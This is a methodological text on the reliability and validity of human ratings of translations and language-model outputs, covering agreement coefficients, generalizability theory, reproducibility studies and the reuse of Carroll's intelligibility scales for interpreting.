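Ratings can show a clear difference between two conditions even when raters agree very little. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested whether models write differently when instructions arrive in pieces instead of all at once. Three raters scored 100 responses, in 50 matched pairs, on five qualities. Their alphas ranged from .04 for originality to .23 for craft, and they gave exactly the same craft score only 39% of the time. But the average craft score was 3.56 when instructions arrived all at once and 3.10 when they arrived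 in pieces. The response to all-at-once instructions scored higher in 34 pairs and lower in 10. Averaging over three raters and 50 pairs removed enough of the individual error to show the difference.

Low reliability causes more trouble when researchers use the scores to test an automatic scorer. Random error in the human averages limits how closely anything can correlate with them, and the limit is roughly the square root of their reliability. An alpha of .23 for craft becomes about .48 for the average of three raters, which puts the limit near .69. The study's automatic scores correlated with the human averages at .62, close to that limit. For originality, the limit is .32, but the automatic scores reached .44. The limit is only approximate because estimates from 100 responses are rough and differences in rater severity lower alpha more than they lower a correlation.

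### Restricted range in Carroll's ratings

Carroll published the figures that show restricted range in real ratings. He estimated how much of the variance in his raters' scores came from each source. For the students who knew no Russian, the estimates were:

| Source of variance | Intelligibility | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: some of the six are better on average | 2.2747 | 2.0150 |
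| Sentence: some are harder to translate, whoever does it | .5141 | 1.0277 |
| Translation by passage: a translation does better on some passages than others | .0781 | .0278 |
| Translation by sentence: a translation does better on some sentences than others | .7928 | 1.6424 |
| Error: raters give the same translated sentence different scores | 1.4133 | 3.0753 |

The passages contributed no measurable variance. Every source of variance in the table except error is a real difference between the things rated. For intelligibility, these differences account for 3.66 of the total variance of 5.07, so one rater's reliability across all six translations is 3.66/5.07, or .72.

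If a researcher evaluated only one of the six translations, the variance between translations would disappear, leaving a variance of 1.39 from real differences and a total variance of 2.80. One rater's reliability would fall to .50, even with the same raters, sentences and scale. This assumes that raters were equally consistent on every translation, which the published estimates do not show.

Averaging three raters' intelligibility scores raised reliability to .89 across all six translations and to .75 within a single translation. For informativeness, one rater's reliability across all six was only about .61, so it would take about five raters to reach the same .89. Among raters who read Russian, one rater's reliability was about .63 for intelligibility and .53 for informativeness.

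The .50 is a better guide than the .72 to what researchers should expect today. Carroll rated three good translations alongside three poor ones, whereas the leading systems in a current contest are often close in quality. This closeness, as well as careless or confused raters, may explain some of the low alphas in recent translation studies. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* adds that as systems improve, they differ increasingly in minor errors, on which raters agree less than on major ones.

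### Generalizability theory

Carroll was doing an early version of what psychologists now call generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that older methods lump all inconsistency together as a single error, while generalizability theory divides it among its sources, such as raters, tasks and occasions, which it calls facets. In a G study, the researcher estimates the variance that each facet contributes. In a D (decision) study, the researcher uses these estimates to work out which design would give reliable scores at an acceptable cost.

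In one study of an examination in Chinese, thirty learners each wrote two stories and two emails, and two human examiners and seven language models scored all 120 texts. The researchers made separate estimates for raters and tasks, so they could compare how much another examiner or another writing task would improve reliability. The human examiners were more reliable overall than the models, and combining their scores with the models' scores improved reliability.

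Carroll's variances allow a D study for translations. Suppose a researcher wants to compare two translations of the same sentences. The difficulty of the sentences cancels out because both translators faced the same ones. With *p* passages, *s* sentences in total and *r* raters for each translated sentence, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is the square root of

2 × (.0781/*p* + .7928/*s* + 1.4133/(*sr*))

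Each of the following designs uses 108 ratings per translation.

| Passages | Sentences | Raters per sentence | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 3 | .33 |
| 4 | 108 | 1 | .28 |
| 12 | 108 | 1 | .23 |
| 36 | 108 | 1 | .21 |

Having three people rate the same sentence is the least efficient use of the money. Rating new sentences instead reduces both the error from raters and the error from the choice of sentences. New passages help for a similar reason, since a translator may happen to be good at passages about logic. This favours the WMT contest's practice of spreading raters over many segments. The researcher still needs some double ratings to estimate the raters' error.

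None of the four designs could detect the 0.09-point gap between the two best human translations of 1966. Reducing the standard error to half that gap would take about 2,250 sentences, each from a different passage. These calculations are rough, particularly for passages, because the estimate of the passage effect comes from only four passages.

The table also assumes that each rater scores both translations equally often, as in Carroll's experiment. He treated differences in severity between raters as part of the error and reported that they were small. In a study with fewer or less carefully chosen raters, severity would need to be estimated separately.

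### High agreement on Egyptian Arabic

A wide range of scores can raise alpha just as a narrow one lowers it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* examined WMT scores from 2025 and found generally low agreement. One exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha between human raters was above .90 on every type of text. In a sample of the ratings that the researchers checked to find out why, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety. Raters had followed the instruction to give a 0 to a translation in the wrong language or variety.

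Shared zeros can raise alpha sharply. Suppose, for example, that two raters give a 0 to the same 60% of the translations and score the rest independently and at random between 40 and 100. The average squared difference between their scores is 240, while the average expected by chance is about 2,590, so alpha is 1 − 240/2,590, or .91. Calculated only on the 40% with nonzero scores, alpha would be 0.

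The alpha of .90 shows that the Egyptian raters recognised the wrong variety and followed the rule. They may well have agreed on the remaining translations too, but the .90 does not show this. Several language models had the same rule in their instructions but gave high scores to accurate translations in the wrong variety, and their agreement with the human raters was negative. The human alpha is therefore good evidence that raters agreed on which variety a translation was in, but weak evidence that they agreed on how good an Egyptian translation was. Researchers can separate the two by reporting alpha both with and without the outputs that scored 0 under a fixed rule.

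### Coefficients that stay high when scores cluster

Some researchers respond to restricted range by choosing a coefficient that it doesn't lower. One such coefficient is Gwet's AC1. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters answered yes to the question of whether something was complete in only 11.8% of cases. Fleiss's kappa for these answers was .411 and AC1 was .846. Both figures imply that two raters gave the same answer about 88% of the time. They differ in how much of that agreement the formula attributes to chance:

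- For kappa, chance agreement is .118² + .882², or about .79, because two people who both say no most of the time will usually match.
- For AC1, it is 2 × .118 × .882, or about .21. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on difficult items, and that few items can have been difficult if nearly all the answers were the same.

Neither coefficient shows how often a second rater agrees when the first says yes. The figures above imply that this happened only about half the time. That is poor agreement if the study needs to find the complete items, regardless of AC1, but it is good enough if the study only needs to establish that most items were incomplete.

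Another index, r*wg, compares the variance between raters with the largest variance the scale allows. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used it for 8,617 texts in six languages, including translations, summaries and answers to questions. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The index was .84 overall, and Alam and colleagues took this as a sign that the ratings were reliable. But the average score was 4.33, near the top of the scale, where raters have less room to differ.

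With two raters on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible squared difference is 16, so the index is 1 minus the average squared difference divided by 16. Suppose two raters never read the texts. Each gives a 5 to a random 60% of them and a 4 to another 25%, and divides the rest evenly among 3, 2 and 1. Their average score is 4.3, their average squared difference is 2.42, and the index is .85, while alpha would be about 0. The index has the same weakness on the two invented sets of sentences, where it is .99 for both on a nine-point scale.

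There is no evidence that these raters were guessing, but the index could not have shown it if they were. The index was also lowest, at .73, for paraphrases, which had the lowest average score, 3.84. Alam and colleagues attribute the lower index partly to paraphrases being more subjective to judge. A wider spread of scores would also have lowered the index, even if paraphrases were no harder to judge.

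An index like this can support the claim that raters rarely gave very different scores, but not that they could tell good texts from bad ones. To support the second claim, a researcher needs alpha or an intraclass correlation, along with the distribution of scores so that readers can see whether the range was narrow.

### The .667 and .800 thresholds

The best-known thresholds for alpha began as one research group's working rule. Klaus Krippendorff published them in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. In studies of television, he and his colleagues had reported only on variables with reliability above .8, though they allowed cautious conclusions from those between .67 and .8. He suggested that others might use the same guideline, but he did not derive the numbers mathematically.

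The rule made sense for content analysis, where researchers often test agreement on a sample and then have one coder label each remaining item, so the reliability of a single coder matters. A translation contest averages hundreds of scores per system, so a single-rater alpha of .5 may be enough. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* uses .667 as its threshold but acknowledges that this may be unrealistic for marking translation errors, which is difficult and subjective. It calls for separate standards for different text lengths, subjects and numbers of ratings.

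Other conventions set different limits. In 1977 Landis and Koch labelled kappas from .61 to .80 "substantial", although Krippendorff would have rejected a .61. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures, reports that researchers in psychology and medicine often look for an intraclass correlation above .75, and that figures from different measures are not always comparable. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, calls any standard for a good kappa fairly arbitrary, because the same kappa is harder to reach on some data sets than on others. In Carroll's experiment, for example, one student would pass the .667 standard across all six translations but fail it within a single translation.

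Fixed thresholds for agreement keep researchers from deciding what counts as acceptable after seeing their own results. A better way to prevent this is to state before the study how large a difference between systems the ratings must detect, and then check the standard error of that difference.

Scores can pass an agreement threshold and still be unsafe to use as the correct answers. Suppose half of a set of comments break a website's rules, and two raters each label 95% of the comments correctly, with independent errors. Their alpha is about .81. A program that is always right will match one rater's labels 95% of the time. A program that repeats all of that rater's mistakes and makes as many of its own will also match that rater's labels 95% of the time, though it is right only 90% of the time. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give a similar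 example with a less accurate set of labels. They argue that when an item has no single correct answer, researchers should compare a program with each rater separately and average the results. Comparing it with the majority vote treats a comment that 60% of people find offensive the same as one that 90% find offensive.

### Small reliability samples

Many studies calculate agreement on a small part of their data. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) calculated alpha between human experts and a language model from 14 items, and also separately for three categories of four, five and five items.

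With four items, changing one answer can lower alpha from 1 to 0. Suppose two raters answer yes or no about four items and agree on all of them, with three yeses and one no, so alpha is 1. If one rater changes a yes to a no, alpha falls to .53. If one rater instead changes their no to a yes, alpha falls to 0, because seven of the eight answers are then yes, and chance would produce as much agreement as the raters reached.

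Rating more items makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. Suppose two raters score each item and the estimated single-rater intraclass correlation is .50. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval depends on the number of items as follows.

| Items | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.42 to .93 |
| 14 | .00 to .80 |
| 50 | .26 to .68 |
| 190 | .39 to .60 |

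In the survey by Mei and colleagues, the median sample among papers that reported agreement was 190 items. That is enough to tell moderate agreement from very good agreement, but not .50 from .55. With 14 items, a researcher can hardly rule out either that the ratings are worthless or that they are good. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an interval of .535 to .604 around its alpha of .571, so readers can judge how precise the estimate is.

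A hand-picked reliability sample can mislead as much as a small one. If researchers pick clearly good and clearly bad examples, the range of quality is wider than in the main study and agreement will look better than it is. Pooling different kinds of items can have a similar effect. The 14 items above included reasoning, retrieval and text generation tasks, so the overall alpha also reflects differences between these categories and can be higher than the alpha within any one of them. Researchers should therefore draw the reliability sample at random from the items the study will rate.

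### Whether a second team gets the same result

Agreement within a panel does not show that another team, with its own raters, would reach the same conclusion. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, tests this by repeating published human evaluations. In 2023 the organisers estimated that outsiders could rerun only about 5% of human evaluations from the published information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. Almost all the experiments they then selected had flaws, so they decided instead to standardise each experiment first and have two laboratories carry it out.

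Two laboratories repeated an evaluation of DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic text. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser compared the fluency of its output with that of several other systems and could not reproduce the original results. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the texts. The researchers could not trace the cause because they had limited information about the first study and no access to its participant pool or individual answers. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, the other laboratory's raters did find the DExperts texts less toxic and more fluent, but they scored all the systems higher than the original raters had, including those DExperts was meant to improve on.

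The second result is the more common partial success in rating studies, and it limits how readers can use published scores. If a new group of raters can score every system higher, a system that averaged 4.2 in one study is not necessarily better than one that averaged 3.9 in another. Systems can be compared directly only if the same raters scored them under the same conditions, or if they are linked by shared items, as in the Rasch model.

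Repeated studies rarely produce identical numbers, so researchers need a way to say how close they came. Anja Belz, one of ReproHum's leaders, uses a coefficient of variation with a correction for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026) gives the formula:

*CV** = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s** / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is their average and *s** is an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. If a system averaged 4.0 in the original study and 3.6 in the repetition, *m* is 3.8, *s** is about .35 and the coefficient is about 10%. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 and we subtract 1 from both scores, so that the worst possible score is 0, the coefficient rises to 14%. Coefficients from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat their scales the same way.

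This measure also does not show whether the original conclusion held. Two systems with similar original averages could each stay within 10% of those averages and still change places. All the scores could also rise while the better system stayed ahead, as in the second DExperts repetition.

Generalizability theory can treat the team as another facet. Suppose the measured gap between two systems varies from team to team with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, because teams recruit and brief their raters differently. Adding raters to one team does not reduce this 0.2, but averaging the results of two teams reduces it to about 0.14.

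## Checking that scores measure the intended quality

Two laboratories can agree on scores that measure the wrong quality, just as the raters on the steady panel agreed while rewarding length. Researchers check for this by asking whether the scale covers the whole quality, whether scores follow a measure taken outside the panel, whether criteria that should differ do differ, and whether irrelevant features change the score. This order makes sense because researchers can find a gap in coverage before paying any raters, while testing for irrelevant features usually requires specially written texts.

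### Validating an interpretation

Most measurement theorists think the validity of a scale depends on what someone concludes from its scores. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that one validates not a test "but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). Samuel Messick later argued that every interpretation and use of a score needs its own evidence, a view that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to automatic metrics for generated text. Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure in which the researcher writes down each step from the scores to the conclusion, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful steps.

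Carroll's students gave the published translation an average of 8.30 for intelligibility. Someone might draw any of these conclusions from it:

- The students found the sampled sentences easy to read. The ratings themselves are nearly all the evidence this needs.
- Engineers will find the book easy to read. This also assumes that engineers read like Harvard students and that sentences are as clear in context as they are alone.
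- Engineers can rely on what the book tells them. Intelligibility ratings give almost no support for this, because a clear sentence can be wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues make the same point about tests of AI systems. The further a claim goes beyond what researchers measured, the more evidence it needs. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a system can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

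Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagreed with Messick in 2004, arguing that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen also objected to Messick's putting every kind of evidence under one heading, since a test that predicts something useful may be good enough for that purpose even if nobody can define what it measures. Borsboom's condition is useful for rating studies because it suggests an experiment in which researchers deliberately change the intended quality in a text and check whether the score changes with it.

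This theory is old in psychology but fairly new to people who evaluate AI. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that the field still gives it limited attention. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from political science: a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, an instrument such as a rating scale, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Carroll, by contrast, defined intelligibility and fidelity before he built his scales.

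### Coverage of the quality

A researcher can check whether the scales cover the intended quality by listing its parts and writing beside each one the scale or definition that deals with it. For the translation of a safety notice, the parts might be correct instructions, correct technical terms, completeness and ease of reading. Any part with nothing beside it is not being measured. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) recommends something similar for examinations, with a documented link between the scoring instructions and the definition of the skill, and training examples that contain no irrelevant features.

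Checking whether rating instructions cover the intended quality requires a definition of that quality. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of asking crowdworkers whether a text is stereotyping before anyone has settled what counts as a stereotype. Without that definition, nobody can say what the instructions have left out.

Ratings can also reveal gaps that a list misses, particularly when raters give one overall score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how far each kind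 of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. The overall score therefore gives accuracy little weight and would mislead someone who read it as a measure of trustworthiness.

Four kinds of error had no effect on the score, but they were also the rarest, so this does not show that raters ignore them. Researchers need enough texts with a given error to find out whether it affects the score.

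The second group also gave overall scores after marking errors, and in almost every case these scores were more closely related to the errors than the first group's. Earlier questions can therefore change what a rating covers, even when the rating question is worded the same way.

### Reading times and comprehension tests

Carroll found an almost linear relationship between average reading times and average intelligibility scores, and took it as evidence that the scale's steps are equal. It is also good evidence that the scores reflect more than raters' taste for elegant prose.

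But the measured times were not entirely independent of the ratings, because the same people produced both and the times included choosing a score. Some of Carroll's definitions also refer to how long a reader needs, so a rater who had spent half a minute on a sentence had a reason to give it a low score for that alone.

Reading times are also very noisy. By Carroll's estimates, real differences between the translated sentences account for about 35% of the variance in one rater's times, compared with 72% for one rater's intelligibility scores. The straight line appears because each translation's average comes from 432 readings. A single reading time is too noisy to check a single rating.

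Reading times do not show whether a translation is correct either. The students spent an average of 4.33 seconds on the fluent sentence that wrongly said every machine was far from being an automaton, and the same average time on another human translator's correct version. The times do support the intelligibility scale.

Carroll thought the validity of his ratings "more or less self-evident", but he still wanted someone to compare them with a reading-comprehension test like Pfafflin's. Such a test can catch misunderstandings that a rater doesn't notice and so can't report.

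Pfafflin gave eight passages from a Russian engineering journal to 64 technical staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Each person read four in human translation and four in machine translation, then answered multiple-choice questions without looking back. The questions were the same for both versions. A separate group answered them without reading the passages, to show how many questions people could get right from general knowledge and guessing.

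| Condition | Average correct out of 41 |
|---|---|
| No text | 14.6 |
| Machine translation, from memory | 28.4 |
| Human translation, from memory | 32.7 |
| Machine translation, text available | 32.2 |
| Human translation, text available | 34.1 |

People scored 14.6 without reading any text. When readers answered from memory, the machine translations raised scores above that level by about three-quarters as much as the human ones did. In another group, who could look back at the text, the figure was about 90%, and the difference between machine and human translations was not statistically significant. Yet only 10% of the readers who gave an opinion called the machine translations adequate in themselves, compared with 87% for the human ones. Pfafflin suggested that bad grammar annoyed people and that the machine versions took more effort to understand. The opinions may have fairly measured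 how unpleasant the texts were to read, but they would have been a poor guide to how much readers learned.

Her ratings of sentence clarity correlated only weakly with comprehension errors, and the correlation was not significant. She did not conclude that the ratings were invalid, because fewer than half of the sentences in the passages had ratings and the errors also depended on how hard the passages and questions were. She also pointed out that the comprehension test was less sensitive than the ratings, and that multiple-choice questions may miss something that people reading for general information need. But ratings may be too sensitive, and show a reliable difference between two translations that doesn't matter to their users.

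Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) also found that ratings did not match comprehension, in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 medical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. They recruited 150 crowdworkers without medical training, who rated the summaries from 1 to 5 and answered three questions about the study's purpose, methods and findings. The workers rated the human and machine summaries about equally, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. Three common readability formulas matched comprehension even less well than the ratings did, because they scored the machine summaries as easier to read.

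The result depends partly on the questions, which a language model wrote and the researchers reviewed. Questions based on the human summary would favour it, while questions based on the abstract would favour whichever summary stayed closest to the abstract. When workers wrote down what they remembered, the human summaries had no significant advantage, although the researchers scored this only by counting shared words. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study is weak evidence of how well current systems write summaries. It is better evidence about raters, who found the two kinds of summary equally simple but understood the human ones better.

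Within the more carefully filtered data, higher ratings on each of the five criteria went with better answers to the comprehension questions, but the relationship was weak. A rating one standard deviation higher predicted an increase of only .037 to .048 in the normalised comprehension score. Simplicity, the criterion that seems closest to understanding, had the lowest figure, though the five are too close together to rank. Workers also answered the questions before they rated simplicity, so some may have rated a summary as hard because the questions were hard.

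Whether ratings track comprehension can depend on who gives them. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), people watched German speech with live translated subtitles and pressed buttons throughout to rate the subtitles from 0 to 3. For each comprehension question, the researchers compared the rating at the moment the speaker had given the needed information with whether the viewer had understood it. Among viewers who knew no German, ratings and comprehension were probably unrelated, because these viewers could not tell whether the subtitles were right. The study suggests that viewers with some German could just give ratings, without the laborious questionnaire, and that the others could just answer questions.

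### Criteria that should come apart

If two scales measure different qualities, some texts should score well on one and badly on the other. Carroll's averages seem to fail this check, because the two scores for each translation add up to about 10. His results for individual sentences look very different. The table gives the students' scores for two of these sentences, with intelligibility first and informativeness second.

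| Translation | "By no means every machine" | "What degree of automation" |
|---|---|---|
| Published human | 8.33 + 5.67 = 14.0 | 8.00 + 1.67 = 9.7 |
| Rapid human, first translator | 8.67 + 1.33 = 10.0 | 8.67 + 1.67 = 10.3 |
| Rapid human, second translator | 7.33 + 2.00 = 9.3 | 8.00 + 1.33 = 9.3 |
| Machine program B | 7.00 + 2.33 = 9.3 | 5.33 + 1.00 = 6.3 |
| Machine program A | 7.00 + 2.00 = 9.0 | 3.67 + 3.00 = 6.7 |
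| Machine program C | 2.67 + 7.33 = 10.0 | 5.00 + 7.67 = 12.7 |

The 12 sums range from 6.3 to 14.0 and average 9.7. Over a whole translation, the high sums of misleading sentences offset the low sums of clumsy but adequate ones, such as program B's question beginning "Which degree of automation gives at present a right to call". Researchers who reported only averages would conclude that the second scale was a waste of money, although only that scale caught the published translator's mistake.

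Some of this scatter is noise. If raters' errors on the two scales are independent, Carroll's variances imply that the sum for a sentence with three raters will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.2. He had 864 translated sentences, so one or two could have sums as extreme as 14.0 by chance. The best reason to think this sentence's sum is not just chance is that the error is visible in the English. The readers of Russian also noticed it, and their scores added up to 12.0.

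A researcher can separate noise from real overlap by comparing the correlation between two criteria with the highest correlation their reliability allows:

*r*<sub>true</sub> = *r* / √(*R*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are their reliabilities. For averages of three of Carroll's students, reliability was about .89 for intelligibility and .82 for informativeness, which makes the denominator .85. If the scores for single sentences correlated at −.85, the corrected figure would be about −1, and the raters would not be distinguishing the two qualities. If they correlated at −.60, the corrected figure would be −.70, so the qualities being measured could differ. The correction assumes that errors in the two sets of scores are independent, so a halo effect will make it misleading.

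Hosking and colleagues tested for this overlap by showing raters some responses that a model had written to a different request. The swap made these responses irrelevant but did not change whether they contained factual errors or contradicted themselves, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked the swapped responses down for relevance, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They correctly gave the same scores for refusal and repetition, so they could keep some criteria apart. Guo and colleagues' figures may show a similar overlap, since five supposedly different ratings all predicted comprehension about equally well.

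### Tone and length

Pfafflin wrote in 1965 that evaluation would change radically if programs learned to produce grammatical but not necessarily accurate translations. Language models now make their mistakes in grammatical prose, and a confident tone can make those mistakes harder to notice.

Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. They then fact-checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate how many contained errors.

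| Tone | Texts in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Texts in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in the reverse of the true order. They found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most. If the tones had been three competing systems, anyone choosing by these ratings would have picked the least accurate one. The same pool of raters judged all three kinds of text under the same instructions, but as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, applying the same procedure to everything is not enough to make a comparison valid.

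The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers spread their sample over five styles of writing, so each figure in the last column comes from about 60 texts, and because the people who checked the texts knew what the experiment was about. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Their shorter length explains why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers noticed a larger share of those errors.

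The raters may have had too little time to check facts, and so had to judge the texts by how they sounded. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two texts for seven kinds of error. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes for both texts.

Assertiveness also correlated at .68 with overall quality scores. This could reflect a bias, but better answers may also deserve more confidence. Scores also rose with length until the texts began to repeat themselves, which is ambiguous in the same way. Carroll noted that his data could show whether he was right to let length affect his ratings. Pfafflin did test for an effect of length and found no relation between a sentence's length and its clarity after controlling for how hard the sentence was in human translation. Her sentences came from a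 single machine translation system, so the result may not hold for texts whose writers can choose how much to say.

A clean test changes the quality and the irrelevant feature separately. Suppose a researcher takes 40 correct answers and writes four versions of each, with or without one factual error and in a plain or a confident tone. Each rater sees only one version of an answer and scores its accuracy from 1 to 9. The averages might be:

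| | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| One error | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The error lowers the score by 2.5 points in a plain answer and by 1.0 in a confident one. A confident tone adds only 0.4 points when the answer is right, so a study that tested only correct answers would have found almost no bias. The plain and confident versions must make the same claims, which is hard to ensure. "The museum may be free on Sundays" claims less than "The museum is free on Sundays", so a rater can reasonably penalise the first less for being wrong. It is safer to add a confident phrase that carries no information, such as "As any guidebook will tell you".

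## Reusing a scale for a different task

When a scale passes these checks, the evidence covers only the kind of text and the kind of rater tested. How much of it applies to another task depends on what has changed.

### What can change

Suppose a museum has a tested five-point scale for the clarity of translated wall labels and wants to use it for translated audio guides. Visitors will now listen to three minutes of speech instead of reading two sentences. The museum used the old scores to choose between two translators, but it will use the new ones to decide whether a guide is good enough to release.

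| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Check that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of output | That the definitions cover the faults that occur | Collect faults from a sample of the new output and look for a definition that deals with each |
| Unit rated | The reliability of one rating | Rate some outputs both in parts and as wholes, and compare the results |
| Written or spoken form | That raters judge the intended quality | Give one group transcripts and another group recordings of the same words |
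| Raters | That raters agree and are about equally severe | Have the new raters score items that the old raters scored |
| Range of quality | Agreement coefficients and average scores | Recalculate agreement on the new material, and mix in items with known scores |
| Decision | That the scores are precise enough and track what matters | Work out the smallest difference that would change the decision, and compare some scores with an outcome such as comprehension |

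Changing the unit that raters score can change the result even if their opinion of each sentence stays the same. Suppose nine of the ten sentences in an audio guide are clear, and the tenth, which explains where the emergency exit is, makes no sense. The guide might average 4.6 out of 5 if raters score each sentence separately, but a rater who hears the whole guide might give it a 2.

People can easily overlook that they are using a scale for a new decision, because the scale, the raters and the texts can all stay the same. A museum might use ratings to choose between two translators, then use the same scale to decide whether an audio guide is clear enough to publish. If every rater is a point too harsh, the museum will still choose the right translator, since both lose a point, but it might reject an audio guide that visitors would have found clear. Evidence that a scale ranks outputs correctly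 therefore doesn't justify a pass mark.

### Carroll's scales and Swedish interpreters

Gerver applied Carroll's scales to interpreting in 1971 and Anderson did so in 1979, before Tiselius used them. Anderson doubted that they were fine enough for interpreters' output. Most later researchers preferred to assess components of an interpretation separately. Tiselius (2013), in *Experience and Expertise in Conference Interpreting*, explains why she went back to overall scores. In experiments by Collados Aís and her colleagues, raters gave the same speech lower scores for accuracy when they heard it in a foreign accent, although they had said beforehand that accent was unimportant. Transcripts remove the influence of accent, which an overall scale doesn't, and Tiselius had her raters read instead of listen.

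She rewrote the definitions for spoken Swedish and merged points that were very similar, reducing the scale from nine points to six. Merging can make the steps unequal, and Carroll had tried to make them equal by sorting sentences into piles. For example, if a researcher merges 9 with 8, 7 with 6 and 5 with 4, and keeps 3, 2 and 1 as they are, the new 6 stands for about 8.5 on the old scale, the new 5 for 6.5 and the new 4 for 4.5. An interpreter whose two excerpts get a 5 and a 2 then averages 3.5, the same as one whose excerpts get a 4 and a 3, but on the old scale the first would have averaged 4.25 and the second 3.75. Sorting Swedish excerpts into six new piles would show whether the steps still looked equal.

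The informativeness scale also seems to have changed direction. A high score was bad on Carroll's version, but Tiselius describes the scale as measuring how much of the speaker's information the interpretation keeps, which would make a high score good. Anyone comparing her averages with Carroll's should first check the wording of the grading sheet. She also points out that a full score may not be ideal for an interpreter, because an exact match with the original could be a word-for-word rendition that nobody can understand.

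*Revisiting Carroll's scales* (Tiselius, 2009) reports a trial that used recordings of nine people interpreting the same English speech into Swedish. Three were students who had never interpreted, three had two years of professional experience and three had at least 25 years. Tiselius transcribed the recordings, normalised the spelling and syntax, cut each transcript into 18 excerpts and mixed them at random. Six university students and six professional interpreters graded the excerpts.

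Both groups of raters separated the three levels of experience on both scales, except that their intelligibility ratings did not differ significantly between interpreters with two years of experience and those with 25. This makes sense, since the less experienced interpreters had already passed a test for the European institutions and could speak clear Swedish. Agreement within each group of raters was acceptable, and slightly higher among the interpreters than the students. A later analysis found no significant difference between the two groups' ratings.

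The trial shows that students can use the adapted scales to tell complete beginners from professionals, but it shows little else. There were 162 excerpts, but only three people at each level. If each person counts once, chance alone would place all three people in one group above all three in another, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The similarity between the two groups of raters is also hard to interpret. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of half a point, two groups of six would have to differ by about 0.64 points, on a scale of only six points, for the difference to be significant in a standard test.

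Tiselius chose transcripts partly because raters might have recognised a colleague's voice, as the main professional association listed only 34 conference interpreters who worked from English into Swedish. In a separate experiment she found no significant difference between grades based on sound and those based on transcripts. But her transcripts had tidier syntax than the audience would have heard, so the intelligibility scores are better evidence about the interpreters' wording than about how easy the interpreters were to follow.

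She then used the scales for a harder question, whether interpreters improve with experience. She had recordings of three interpreters from their student days in the mid-1990s and recorded them interpreting the same speech about fifteen years later. The interpreters who rated these recordings differed so much from one another that she had students rate the recordings too. The students agreed closely with one another, and the two groups' average ratings were about the same. The scores had barely changed in fifteen years, and some had fallen.

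The three interpreters may not have improved, or the scales may have been too blunt to detect improvement. Tiselius argues against bluntness because the scales had separated her earlier groups, where interpreters with 2 and 25 years of experience differed on informativeness. This is some evidence, but with three people at each level, the difference may have come from the individuals rather than their experience. She also suggests that an interpreter who learns to compress a message may lose points for the words left out. That problem would come from reusing a translation scale for interpreting, because interpreters, unlike translators, need to save time.

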